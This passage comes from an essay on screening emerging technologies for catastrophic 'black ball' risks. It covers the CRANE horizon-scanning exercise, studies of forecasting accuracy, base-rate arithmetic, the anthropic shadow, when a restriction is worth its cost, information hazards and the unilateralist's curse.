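Somebody then has to decide which issues deserve action. Wintle and colleagues would leave that to a separate meeting with officials or other users, because importance depends on values as well as evidence. Users can also join from the beginning, which makes them more likely to care about the results, though they may steer the search towards what they already planned to do. In either case the result has to be short, because a busy policymaker may have time to read only 15 to 20 half-page summaries.

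### The CRANE exercise, 2025–26

CRANE is a publicly funded British network for cybersecurity research. Between September 2025 and May 2026 its members looked for technologies that would affect cybersecurity in the next five to ten years. *Technology Trends and Horizon-Scanning Report 1* (Joinson, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of the search in enough detail to show where candidate technologies dropped out.

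Two researchers, with some help from an assistant, compiled a list of more than 80 technologies from forecasts by the consultancies Gartner and Deloitte and the engineers' association IEEE, research funders' plans, government papers and a patent analysis. They cut the list to 63 by merging some technologies, dropping those with no obvious bearing on cybersecurity and moving the most distant to a watch list. They give phage therapy, which uses viruses to kill bacteria, as an example of a dropped technology, but it still appears in their table of the final 63.

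Two AI tools, Claude and Copilot, helped to sort the technologies into nine groups. AI also drafted the descriptions and the likely dates of mainstream adoption, which the researchers then edited. At least one date already looks doubtful. The table puts AI-written software at 2030–2035, but AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. (The table doesn't define mainstream adoption, which makes the date hard to check.)

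In the first Delphi round, 89 people started the questionnaire and 44 finished it. Nearly all of them were academics, and all but one were based in the UK. They ranked the technologies within each group by their likely impact on cybersecurity over ten years. The groups ranged from 3 technologies to 15, so third place could mean last or near the top, and the team had to allow for this by judgement. Respondents who could not decide left a technology where it stood, which means that the starting order may have affected the ranking. The team kept 32 technologies. (The summary of their report gives 26, but the appendix lists 32.)

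In the second round, 26 people scored each technology on two five-point scales, one for the need for new security research and one for the potential for adversaries to exploit the technology. A coding error left out driverless cars, so ten people scored them separately. Several AI technologies scored high on both scales, as did driverless cars, delivery drones, brain-computer interfaces, quantum computing and internet voting.

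Two workshops followed in London, one on AI with 21 participants and one on robotics and automation with 19. Five people attended both. Participants wrote headlines from the future and then worked on "what if" questions that combined a technology and a social problem, such as service robots and an ageing population. They explored the answers on a futures wheel, a diagram with a change at its centre, the direct consequences around it and the indirect ones further out.

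Two analysts identified seven themes and five research gaps in the notes, one of which was the security of devices inside the human body. The team then asked Claude to play two imaginary coders and rate how strongly each theme depended on closing each gap. The two sets of ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.953, where 1 is complete agreement. But the same model played both coders and read the same text, so the agreement shows only that its ratings were consistent. Eight of the 35 theme-gap pairs were rated strong, and the network used the results to prepare its first call for research proposals.

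Joinson and colleagues acknowledge that repeated cutting removed technologies such as opto-electronics, which may soon matter. Bioengineering survived the cuts but got less discussion because of who came to the workshops. They found that the most valuable insights still came from the surveys and workshops, not from the AI tools.

### Mapping the technologies nobody has invented

While CRANE's researchers started from technologies that people were already discussing, Ćirković proposes starting from the structure of technology itself. He points out that policing and global governance, the remedies in Bostrom's paper, apply only once a dangerous technology is in sight. He would rather map the possible technologies and identify the black balls in advance, so that nobody develops them.

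His "tech tree" comes from strategy games, in which a player has to discover some inventions before others become available. With such a tree, an assessor could start from a dangerous technology, trace what it requires and look for a step that is easy to watch or restrict. Ćirković borrows an illustration from Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, in which a character searches a database of all human inventions. Whenever she pulls one out, everything it depends on comes with it.

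He thinks the map is possible because engineers develop, test and improve a technology in steps, and can usually explain each step by what they already know. This works less well for technologies nobody has started to build. For those he turns to exploratory engineering, which the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg define as working out which techniques known physics allows and human scientists might one day develop. An exploratory engineer asks whether a design would break any physical law, and then whether people could plausibly get to it from present techniques, but doesn't have to predict who will build it or when.

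An exploratory engineer would exclude Bostrom's "easy nukes", because known physics rules them out, but would keep laser enrichment of uranium as a possibility. The method depends on the physics being right, however, and the scientists behind the Castle Bravo test were wrong about how lithium would behave despite knowing a great deal of physics.

Ćirković suggests comparing the technologies on the map with methods that score each one on several criteria, allow for imprecise scores, and combine the scores, in the simplest case as a weighted sum. He mentions an application in the aerospace industry, a much smaller problem than mapping all technology.

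Ćirković also considers a harder version of the objection that technology is too complex to map. The worst threats may work through society rather than through a spectacular explosion. Advances in neurotechnology, for instance, might distort public discussion worldwide, as deepfakes do on a small scale. To foresee that, a map would have to include how people react to the technology. He answers both versions with examples of experts who were too pessimistic. Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris, and in 1949 John von Neumann thought computers had reached their limits.

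These examples are weaker than they look because he chose cases in which the pessimists were wrong and left out the projects that did fail. They also concern machines and measurements, while the harder version of the objection is about societies. Still, even a partial map that showed which steps lead to cheap fissile material or engineered pathogens would help, although a good map of dangers is also an information hazard.

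### Naming, dating and foreseeing effects

Ćirković notes that Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, drew inspiration from *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells predicted nuclear war. Wells identified the technology almost two decades early. Identifying a future technology, predicting when it will arrive and predicting its effects on the world take different skills. Forecasters may be good at one and bad at the others, so it helps to look at the evidence for each.

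In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) mainly tested how well forecasters could name future technologies. They took 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources, one of them an adventure novel, and reduced them to 81 statements, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided". Ten senior scientists who worked for the US Army judged the statements, with at least four judging each one. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, a technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product on sale or a system in use. The judges could give partial credit.

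The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar gap in 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those in computers and communications. Albright attributes this to steady trends in cost and performance that were already visible in that field in 1967. If that is right, forecasters should do worse on technologies with no trend to extend, which could easily include a black ball.

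Dates are harder to predict. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 2026 for 2046 would succeed if the technology arrived between 2040 and 2052. Even with this generous window, only 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and 14 per cent of longer ones. Forecasts by experts were the most accurate about whether something would happen, and forecasts from quantitative methods were the most accurate about when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a few years to each would not correct them.

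Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same window to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents. Of the 435 she could check, 128 were about technology, and 37 per cent of those succeeded. The success rate did not fall for longer-range forecasts. It was 34 per cent at ten years and 36 per cent beyond twenty, which conflicts with the sharp drop that Fye and colleagues found.

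Across all subjects, forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and those based on expert opinion only 16 per cent. This is weaker evidence against experts than it seems, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report by Gordon and Helmer, two of the inventors of the Delphi method. Many of the trend forecasts also concerned population growth. Some entries in the RAND report are odd, such as the prediction that the military would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

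| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for the years to 2000 | A panel judged it good and timely | Under 50%; about 80% for computers and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts, short and long | Happened within 30% of the forecast period either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years; 14% beyond |
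| Mullins | 128 technology forecasts of ten years or more | The same 30% window | 37% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | Existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |

The results differ so much partly because the studies used different tests. Kott and Perconti would count a forecast for 2020 as correct if the technology arrived in 2005, while Fye and colleagues would often have counted it as a failure. The 76 per cent figure is somewhat reassuring for someone deciding whether a technology is worth watching, but it doesn't help someone who needs a defence ready in a particular year.

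None of these scores accounts for how hard the forecasts were. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, points out that anybody can get a high score by predicting only easy things, such as world population exceeding five billion in ten years. A fair test needs to compare the forecasts with those from a simple method, such as extending the previous trend. Old forecasters also rarely stated their confidence, and many worded their forecasts too vaguely to check. One wrote in 1964 that "general immunization" against bacteria and viruses would exist in 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several ordinary ones. A more useful entry would be specific and include a probability, such as "a 10 per cent chance that a commercial laser enrichment plant will be running by 2040".

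### Effects, and the technologies that nobody listed

A technology's effects matter most for choosing its colour, but the evidence on them is the thinnest. Kott and Perconti scored technologies on readiness rather than impact, because readiness is easier to judge objectively. The best test of foresight about effects comes from conservation. In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) went back to the 15 topics from their first scan in 2009. They reviewed each topic, counted its mentions in scientific papers and the news, and scored how its importance had changed.

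Five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects and three had not emerged. That is a respectable result for a panel looking for obscure issues. When the researchers questioned conservation organisations in 2010, 77 per cent had not heard of microplastics as an issue. Still, the group assessed its own choices, and news mentions measure attention more than damage. Also, nobody used a less careful method to draw up a second list in 2009 for comparison.

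All these scores also leave out what the forecasters failed to list. Precision is the share of predictions that come true, and recall is the share of important developments that somebody had predicted. Suppose eleven important technologies arrive, and a panel had predicted ten of them and nothing else. Its precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 91 per cent, even if the technology it missed is a black ball, the one it most needed to predict.

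Kott and Perconti measured the precision of forecasts, but not how many technologies the forecasts missed. They call this omission perhaps a far more profound limitation than the subjective judgements in their study. Wintle and colleagues likewise want research on issues that the conservation scans missed. Kott and Perconti also left out all forecasts about nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, so their 76 per cent figure does not cover the weapons most likely to include a black ball.

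Recent work may at least make future scans easier to score. The OECD paper calls for robust standards and describes difficulties in interpreting early signals. NIHR Innovation Observatory's *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) describes a checklist of 35 items that a scan of health technologies should report, 28 of them mandatory. Its developers have tried it on 17 of the Observatory's own reports and still need to test it elsewhere. A checklist does not improve the predictions themselves, but without a record of who took part and how they chose technologies, nobody will be able to work out a decade later why a scan succeeded or failed.

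### How a search goes wrong

Hype can enter a search at the first step. The CRANE researchers took technologies from two stages of Gartner's "hype cycle", including the "peak of inflated expectations". Some software looks for excited language in scientific papers as a sign of an important idea, so it will also find hype. Ćirković cites Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If the law is right, hype first fills the list with technologies that are not ready, and then disappointment leads people to remove them before the real effects begin. A watch list like CRANE's helps, but only if somebody goes back to it.

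A panel's members find it harder to notice that they are like-minded, because their agreement feels like evidence that they are right. CRANE recruited largely through mailing lists for cybersecurity researchers and, unsurprisingly, its panel paid less attention to biology than to AI. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) recommends balancing the sources of information, since none is free of bias. A few virologists or insurers might have made CRANE's panel more balanced, but another hundred people from the same mailing lists would not have.

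Some searches have no category for catastrophe. In May 2026, EU Policy Lab's *Technology Foresight watch at PolyFutures* described a workshop that used material from FUTURINNOV, a project with the European Innovation Council, which funds new companies and research. Participants chose from cards that described emerging technologies, placed them on a grid of timing against impact, and voted for priorities. One said the exercise made them feel "hopeful" and that they enjoyed seeing "beautiful technologies". Participants also discussed misuse, such as AI that manipulates emotions, but the grid's single impact scale did not separate benefit from harm, so a cure for cancer and a new plague would both rank as high impact.

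The purpose of a search can have the same effect. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues wrote their handbook for a body that funds innovation, and they recommend its methods for finding technologies that could "become market leaders". CRANE's second round asked about hostile use but not about the scale of the damage, so a technology that helps thieves could score as high as one that helps mass murderers. The simplest fix is to add a question to every form. Each panellist could name the worst plausible outcome under present defences and roughly estimate the chance that it would reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity dead.

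Finally, a search can identify important issues and still have no effect. Wintle and colleagues say that nobody has tested how well horizon scanning influences policy, and that it is often unclear who should act on the results. A scan may be less likely to have an effect if no official asked for it. Officials who want firm evidence may also distrust a method that looks for issues before much evidence exists. Researchers can be slow to respond too. *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* identifies questions that experts still consider highly relevant but that few review papers have addressed in ten years.

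Better timing and a clear recipient can help. The Centre for Future Generations' *Five emerging technologies to act on now* gives the European Union a short list for its 2024 to 2029 political cycle. Antarctic researchers cut about 1,000 submitted questions to 80 priorities, then went further by working out the cost and feasibility of the research with funders and the people who run polar logistics. National Antarctic programmes have since used the results to set goals and guide investment.

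On a smaller scale, the Australian government has used a biosecurity scanning system called IBIS since 2006. The system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that other farms closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. The government changed its rules, and used aquaculture equipment is now decontaminated when it arrives in Australia.

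## Weighing the chance and the cost of a wrong label

If black balls are rare, even a good screening method produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one technology in 1,000 is black, and that a screen catches 90 per cent of the black ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Those accuracy rates are generous, given the record of forecasters. Out of 100,000 technologies, 100 are black, and the screen flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged technologies, or about 1.8 per cent, are black.

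A flag is still informative, because it raises the chance that a technology is black almost eighteenfold, to 1.8 per cent. Among the technologies that pass, the chance is about 1 in 9,500. But most flagged technologies are not black, so the sensible next step after a flag is to examine the technology again.

Suppose a second assessment is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes. It would keep 81 of the 90 black balls and about 250 of the 4,995 false alarms, so 24 per cent of the technologies flagged twice would be black. A third such assessment would raise this to 85 per cent, but by then the process would have missed 27 of the original 100 black balls, because each round loses a tenth of those that remain. It therefore makes sense to tolerate many false alarms in the first screen so that it misses as few black balls as possible. The closer assessment then needs new evidence,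 such as a laboratory measurement or an independent calculation. Another panel that reads the same papers will probably repeat the same mistakes, and the share of flagged technologies that are black will stay close to 1.8 per cent.

The starting rate also matters a great deal. If one technology in 100 were a black ball, 15 per cent of the flagged ones would be black, but if only one in 10,000 were, the share would be 0.2 per cent. The starting figure for a particular technology should reflect what people already know about it. If chemists already think a technology has an even chance of being black, it still has an almost 10 per cent chance of being black after passing this screen.

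How many false alarms people will accept depends on what happens after a flag and on how frightened they are. Bostrom thinks that if easy nuclear weapons had already ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. The screen above produces about 55 false alarms for every black ball. Bostrom also mentions a milder policy, which would only keep people under weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment. Similarly, a weak flag on a technology justifies a mild measure more readily than a drastic one.

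### What the lack of black balls so far shows

The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession, which can be used to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has occurred s times in n trials, the chance that it occurs in the next one is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no black balls in n draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 safe draws, this is about 0.1 per cent, the rate assumed above.

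Under the rule, the risk grows over a long series of draws. After n safe draws, the chance of at least one black ball in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 safe draws, that chance is 9 per cent for the next 100 draws and 50 per cent for the next 1,000.

Laplace's rule assumes that every possible rate of black balls is equally likely, which means an even chance that the first ball is black. Anyone who thinks low rates are more likely will get a lower answer. The answer also depends on the number of draws, and nobody knows how to count them. The figure of 1 in 500 million from *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is what the rule would give after 500 million safe inventions. Someone who counts only technologies powerful enough to threaten a civilisation might find 30, and the rule would then give about a 3 per cent chance that the next one is a black ball.

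The rule also assumes that future draws resemble past ones. Nielsen gives a reason to doubt this with the example of ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes all the water it touches. He argues that we can't conclude ice-nine is impossible just because it hasn't formed by chance and killed us. Water molecules can take an enormous number of arrangements, and billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Somebody who understood water deeply would not search at random. Dangerous weapons usually come from such directed searches, so nature's long safety record is weak evidence about them.

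Surviving a crisis is weak evidence that it was safe. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. At the lower figure, the chance of avoiding nuclear war was two in three, compared with certainty if there was no danger. Survival therefore favours the view that there was no danger over Kennedy's lower figure by only 1.5 to 1.

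### The anthropic shadow

A less common objection to relying on the past is that nobody can observe a catastrophe that left no observers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the absence of such catastrophes from the record makes extreme risks look smaller than they are.

The main example is a supervolcanic eruption. P is the chance of an eruption in a given period, and Q is the chance that humans survive it. Suppose P is 50 per cent, Q is 10 per cent, and there are 1,000 planets like Earth. An eruption occurs on 500 of them, and observers survive on 50 of those. Observers also live on the 500 planets that had no eruption. So 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Geologists on those 550 planets would estimate the risk at about 9 per cent, when it is really 50 per cent, 5.5 times higher.

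In general, the true chance P of an event is (1 − P + PQ)/Q times the chance that survivors would infer, where Q is the chance of surviving it. This factor is 1 when survival is certain and grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

The physicists Hut and Rees argued that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues answer that any observers would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Tegmark and Bostrom tried to get around this problem in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) by considering when the Earth formed. If planet-destroying events were common, most observers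 would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They inferred that such events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary. He accepts that survivors on planets with a 50 per cent risk would tend to see a rate of 9 per cent. But few such planets would have survivors with a long history. Observers have a 0.25 per cent chance of lasting ten periods if the true risk is 50 per cent, and a 43 per cent chance if it is 9 per cent. Surviving that long therefore favours the lower figure by about 170 to 1. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a good estimate of the true one if the record is long enough.

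He explains this with a dog that usually barks when a coin lands heads. Jacob flips the coin many times, counts the heads and notices that the dog never barked. The silence is surprising, but once he knows the number of heads, he learns nothing more from it about whether the coin is biased. Similarly, a Martian who studies the Earth's eruptions would have existed whatever happened here, but an Earthling with the same record has the same evidence about volcanoes, so the two should reach the same estimate.

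How the observers are selected still matters. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is not evidence about the diet. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence. Thomas thinks humanity's position gives real evidence, as in the second case. He acknowledges that his analysis rests on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own existence. On his approach, the data that Tegmark and Bostrom used would put planet-destroying events at least 4.5 billion years apart, a more reassuring figure than theirs.

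His reply seems right for the volcano model, but we can make decisions about black balls without settling this dispute. A disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity leaves 85 per cent to remember it. Even if we set Q at 0.85 to allow for the people who would not be here, the correction factor cannot exceed 1.18. The fact that no invention has yet caused devastation on this scale is therefore real evidence, almost unaffected by the anthropic shadow. This evidence is limited for the reason Nielsen gives, which is that people have had powerful technologies for only a short time and keep finding new ones on purpose. Ćirković and colleagues also say that we can generally learn little from deep history about dangers that humans create.

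### When a restriction is worth its cost

An assessor can make two mistakes, suppressing a useful technology or admitting a ruinous one. Lifting the restriction usually corrects the first, though too late for the people the technology would have saved in the meantime. The second may be impossible to correct, which is a reason to give it more weight. How much more depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

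Let p be the probability that the technology is black, L the loss if it is, e the share of that loss which a restriction would prevent, and B the benefit that the restriction would forgo. If people leave the technology alone, they gain B and expect to lose p × L. If they restrict it, they give up B and expect to lose p × (1 − e) × L. The restriction is better when the reduction in expected loss is greater than the benefit forgone:

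p × L × e > B

For example, suppose the screen has flagged a technology, so p is 1.8 per cent. Let L be 1.2 billion deaths, the threshold for devastation. Suppose a restriction would prevent a fifth of the expected loss, because other countries would partly ignore it. Suppose also that the technology would save 100,000 lives a year and the restriction would last ten years, so B is a million lives. The restriction saves 0.018 × 1.2 billion × 0.2, or about 4.3 million lives on average. This is more than B, so on these invented figures the restriction is worthwhile.

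The table shows how far each figure can move, with the others fixed, before the answer changes.

| Figure | Value in the example | The restriction stops being worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that it is black | 1.8% | below 0.42% |
| Loss if it is black | 1.2 billion deaths | below 278 million |
| Share of the loss prevented | 20% | below 4.6% |
| Benefit forgone | 1 million lives | above 4.3 million |

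Because the rule multiplies three numbers, a tenfold error in any of them changes the result tenfold, but the numbers are not equally uncertain. The probability falls below 0.42 per cent if black balls are rarer than about 1 in 4,300. By Laplace's rule, the decision would then depend on whether humanity has made more or fewer than about 4,300 comparable inventions, a number nobody can measure. A flag from a general screen is too weak a basis for the decision, so the assessor needs evidence about the particular technology.

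A closer assessment is worth doing because it can reverse the decision. If a second assessment of the kind described above also flags the technology, p rises to 24 per cent and the restriction saves about 59 million lives on average. If the second assessment clears it, p falls to 0.19 per cent and the restriction saves about 450,000 lives on average, fewer than the million forgone. If the assessment takes a year, a pause during that year forgoes 100,000 lives in this example, a tenth of the number forgone under the full restriction.

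People struggle to agree on the size of the loss because some count future generations. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify almost any restriction. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such calculations are often inflated. The people making them may confuse lowering the risk in one period with lowering it for all time, ignore the other dangers that would remain, or neglect how population changes. If those other dangers carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, preventing one disaster now gives humanity an average of only four more complete centuries. Setting the loss at 1.2 billion deaths avoids this argument but understates the harm from a technology that could kill everyone.

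The benefit forgone is also easy to underestimate. It should include the cost of enforcement, the loss of freedom and any resulting delays to protective technology. Bostrom's "bleeding world hypothesis" holds that the world is already losing a great deal through ageing, avoidable suffering and natural disasters. The more strongly someone believes this, the more harm they should expect from each year of delay.

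### The case for precaution

Bostrom argues that people don't need to be sure a black ball exists before they strengthen their defences. He sees the vulnerable world hypothesis as a reason for much stronger policing and global governance, and says the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. This follows from the decision rule, since halving p halves the expected loss that a defence can prevent.

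Bostrom's best argument is that waiting until a danger is plain may leave too little time to act. Negotiating a treaty or building a system of inspection takes years, and a biological discovery might become dangerous within days of publication. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, but decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. The United States alone had spent about $9.3 trillion on nuclear arms, in 2018 dollars. Bostrom does mention a success, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In that case governments had time to see the damage and respond, which they might not have with a black ball.

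This argument supports preparation more than a general ban. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological development would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. A rule that forbade anything with some chance of ruin would contradict itself, since powerful restrictions also carry some chance of ruin. For example, a world government could fall into the hands of people who never give it up. The rule p × L × e > B accounts for this risk if the assessor subtracts the dangers of the restriction from its benefits.

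### The case for permission

The permissive position can rest on a belief about the urn or about governments. The first is Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, that people are extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make extinction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. On this view, society should pursue science openly and ban only clearly harmful applications.

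Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis can both be true, because Nielsen's is about extinction, whereas Bostrom's covers the death of 15 per cent of humanity. Both would hold in a world where technology was bound to kill two billion people but would never kill everyone. Someone could therefore accept the Friendly World Hypothesis and still want strict controls.

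Nielsen implicitly believed the hypothesis for most of his life, but he does not defend it and now thinks it may be "simply wrong". He says it made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but the last hundred years of science ought to raise doubts. He has also met people who prefer not to think about the question and so accept the friendly view without an argument. He adds that intuitions depend on training. An economist and a security expert expect different things from nature, and physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce shocking results. When someone is confident in a judgement, an assessor should therefore ask what that person has spent a career studying.

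In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues against restriction and advises drawing many balls at once, which assumes only that every black ball has an antidote. In his simplest case, the urn holds one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, they get the black one first half the time, but if they draw both at once, they are never without protection.

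The advantage of drawing several balls at once nearly disappears in a larger urn. If people draw from 100 balls one at a time, the black ball still comes before its antidote 50 per cent of the time. Drawing ten at a time lowers this only to about 45 per cent, and they would have to draw 50 at a time to lower it to 25 per cent. In an urn with millions of balls, drawing ten at a time makes almost no difference.

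Tabarrok's argument for speed is stronger. Suppose a danger is due in 20 years and its antidote in 30. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive in 10 and 15 years, and the gap between them would shrink from 10 years to 5. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster in each year of the gap, the chance over the whole gap would fall from 65 to 41 per cent. But the danger would also arrive 10 years sooner, and governments would have less time to agree on laws and treaties. If a single use is enough to cause devastation soon after the discovery, a shorter gap may not help.

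He also doubts that restrictions hit the right targets. A crude filter holds back antidotes along with dangers. With 55 false alarms for every black ball, that is a serious objection to restricting everything a first screen flags. Restrictions may also bind the wrong people. If the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies that wanted it for nuclear power would probably obey, while North Korea might carry on. In that case e would be close to zero, or negative if the ban mainly slowed peaceful or protective work.

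Tabarrok's strongest argument starts from the fact that existing states often subsidise harmful activities, such as burning fossil fuels, even within their own borders, where they have the power to stop. A world state would have the same weaknesses and no rivals. It would want the most destructive weapons for itself so that it could stay in power, and might therefore search the urn for black balls on purpose. This is a good reason to doubt that a body with the power to prevent a disaster would use it to do so, and an assessor should lower e to reflect that doubt.

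The argument is weaker against limited controls. Tabarrok accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that moderate international policing of the riskiest technologies could do some good. Bostrom also recommends starting with such partial measures, though he warns that they may protect only for a time and only against some dangers. They still disagree, mostly about whether to build general powers of control before anyone has identified a particular black ball. The evidence about how states behave is better than the evidence about what is in the urn, and this difference favours starting with controls on particular technologies.

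### When a warning does harm

An assessor who warns everybody about a suspected black ball can create an information hazard. People who hear the warning learn that something dangerous is possible and roughly where to look. Nielsen describes how the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told a journalist that a crude bomb could be made very simply, but held back some of the details. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Nielsen thinks early warnings about AI had a similar effect, because they seem to have inspired several people who wanted power to start what became leading AI companies.

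Trying to suppress a result can also draw attention to it. When scientists debated in public whether to publish certain research on bird flu, the argument may have made the results better known than quiet publication would have. Bostrom calls most scientific self-censorship half-hearted and ineffectual, though he adds that successful attempts might leave no public record. The known cases are therefore a biased sample and may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

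Repeating public information can also add to the danger. The essay *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately leaves out some citations, on the grounds that every link makes hazardous technical details a little easier to find. Each link, like the small private actions in Bostrom's type 2b, does almost no harm on its own.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Other experts cannot check a secret assessment, which matters because most suspicions from a first screen will be wrong. People who could build a defence may not know that one is needed. Governments can also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because its staff believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite.

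In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) discuss work on mousepox, bird flu and a botulinum toxin, and argue that security rules designed for dangerous materials deal poorly with dangerous information. They recommend considering the hazard before anyone does the experiment, asking how much the result would help well-meaning and malicious people, and disclosing it in the way that most favours the well-meaning. For a suspected black ball, this could mean telling vaccine developers or equipment suppliers what to prepare for, and publishing the assessment with the label but without the method.

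### The unilateralist's curse

A decision to publish or to build often belongs to many people, any one of whom can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such a group will act too often, even if every member wants only the common good, because the person who most overestimates the value of acting will act.

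In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with an independent random error. If V is negative, the chance that one person wrongly thinks it positive is 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x. The chance that at least one person does so is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ. Suppose the action is harmful, with V equal to −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone would go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody goes ahead rises to about 50 per cent with four people, 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with twenty.

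The same thing happens to labels, because in practice the outcome depends on the most optimistic laboratory's screen. If five laboratories independently screen a black ball, and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing it, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. With twenty laboratories it is 88 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He expected them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have imported rabbits and had not, but one optimist was enough, and the rabbits eventually destroyed large areas of farmland.

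Voting greatly reduces the problem. If five people consider the same harmful action, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one acts without the others' agreement, but only about a 3 per cent chance that a majority wrongly favours it. If people cannot confer, perhaps because the information is hazardous, each can require the estimated benefit to exceed the harm by a wider margin before acting. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, the best margin for two people is about half the size of a typical error in their estimates, and for four people it equals a typical error. Scientists can also agree to wait. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on safety guidelines.

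The curse also works in reverse when any one member can block an action. If five governments must all approve a useful restriction with a true value of +1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly reject it, even if all of them mean well. Requiring unanimous consent therefore makes it less likely that a hazard will be published, but also less likely that a protective treaty will be adopted.

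A fair objection is that many people who defied their colleagues turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones. They also suggest that scholars used to defer too much to authority, so the curse may once have corrected for excessive caution. They think this is less true of modern science, which rewards people for being first. Their proposal limits what people do alone but leaves them free to disagree and argue.

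Who gets a vote also matters. Some scientists could have learned to build a technology but stayed away because they thought it was dangerous. A panel of only those able to build it would exclude them and so lean towards going ahead.

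## Matching the response to the colour

Knowing a technology's colour is not enough to choose a response. Even white balls need a policy, because their benefits may not spread. Measures that limit the harm from a grey ball may fail completely against a black one.

### Getting the benefits of white balls to everyone

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mother and child in a difficult birth. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the family kept the forceps secret for more than three generations to protect their business, hiding them under the sheets during births. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device that he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were entering standard practice.

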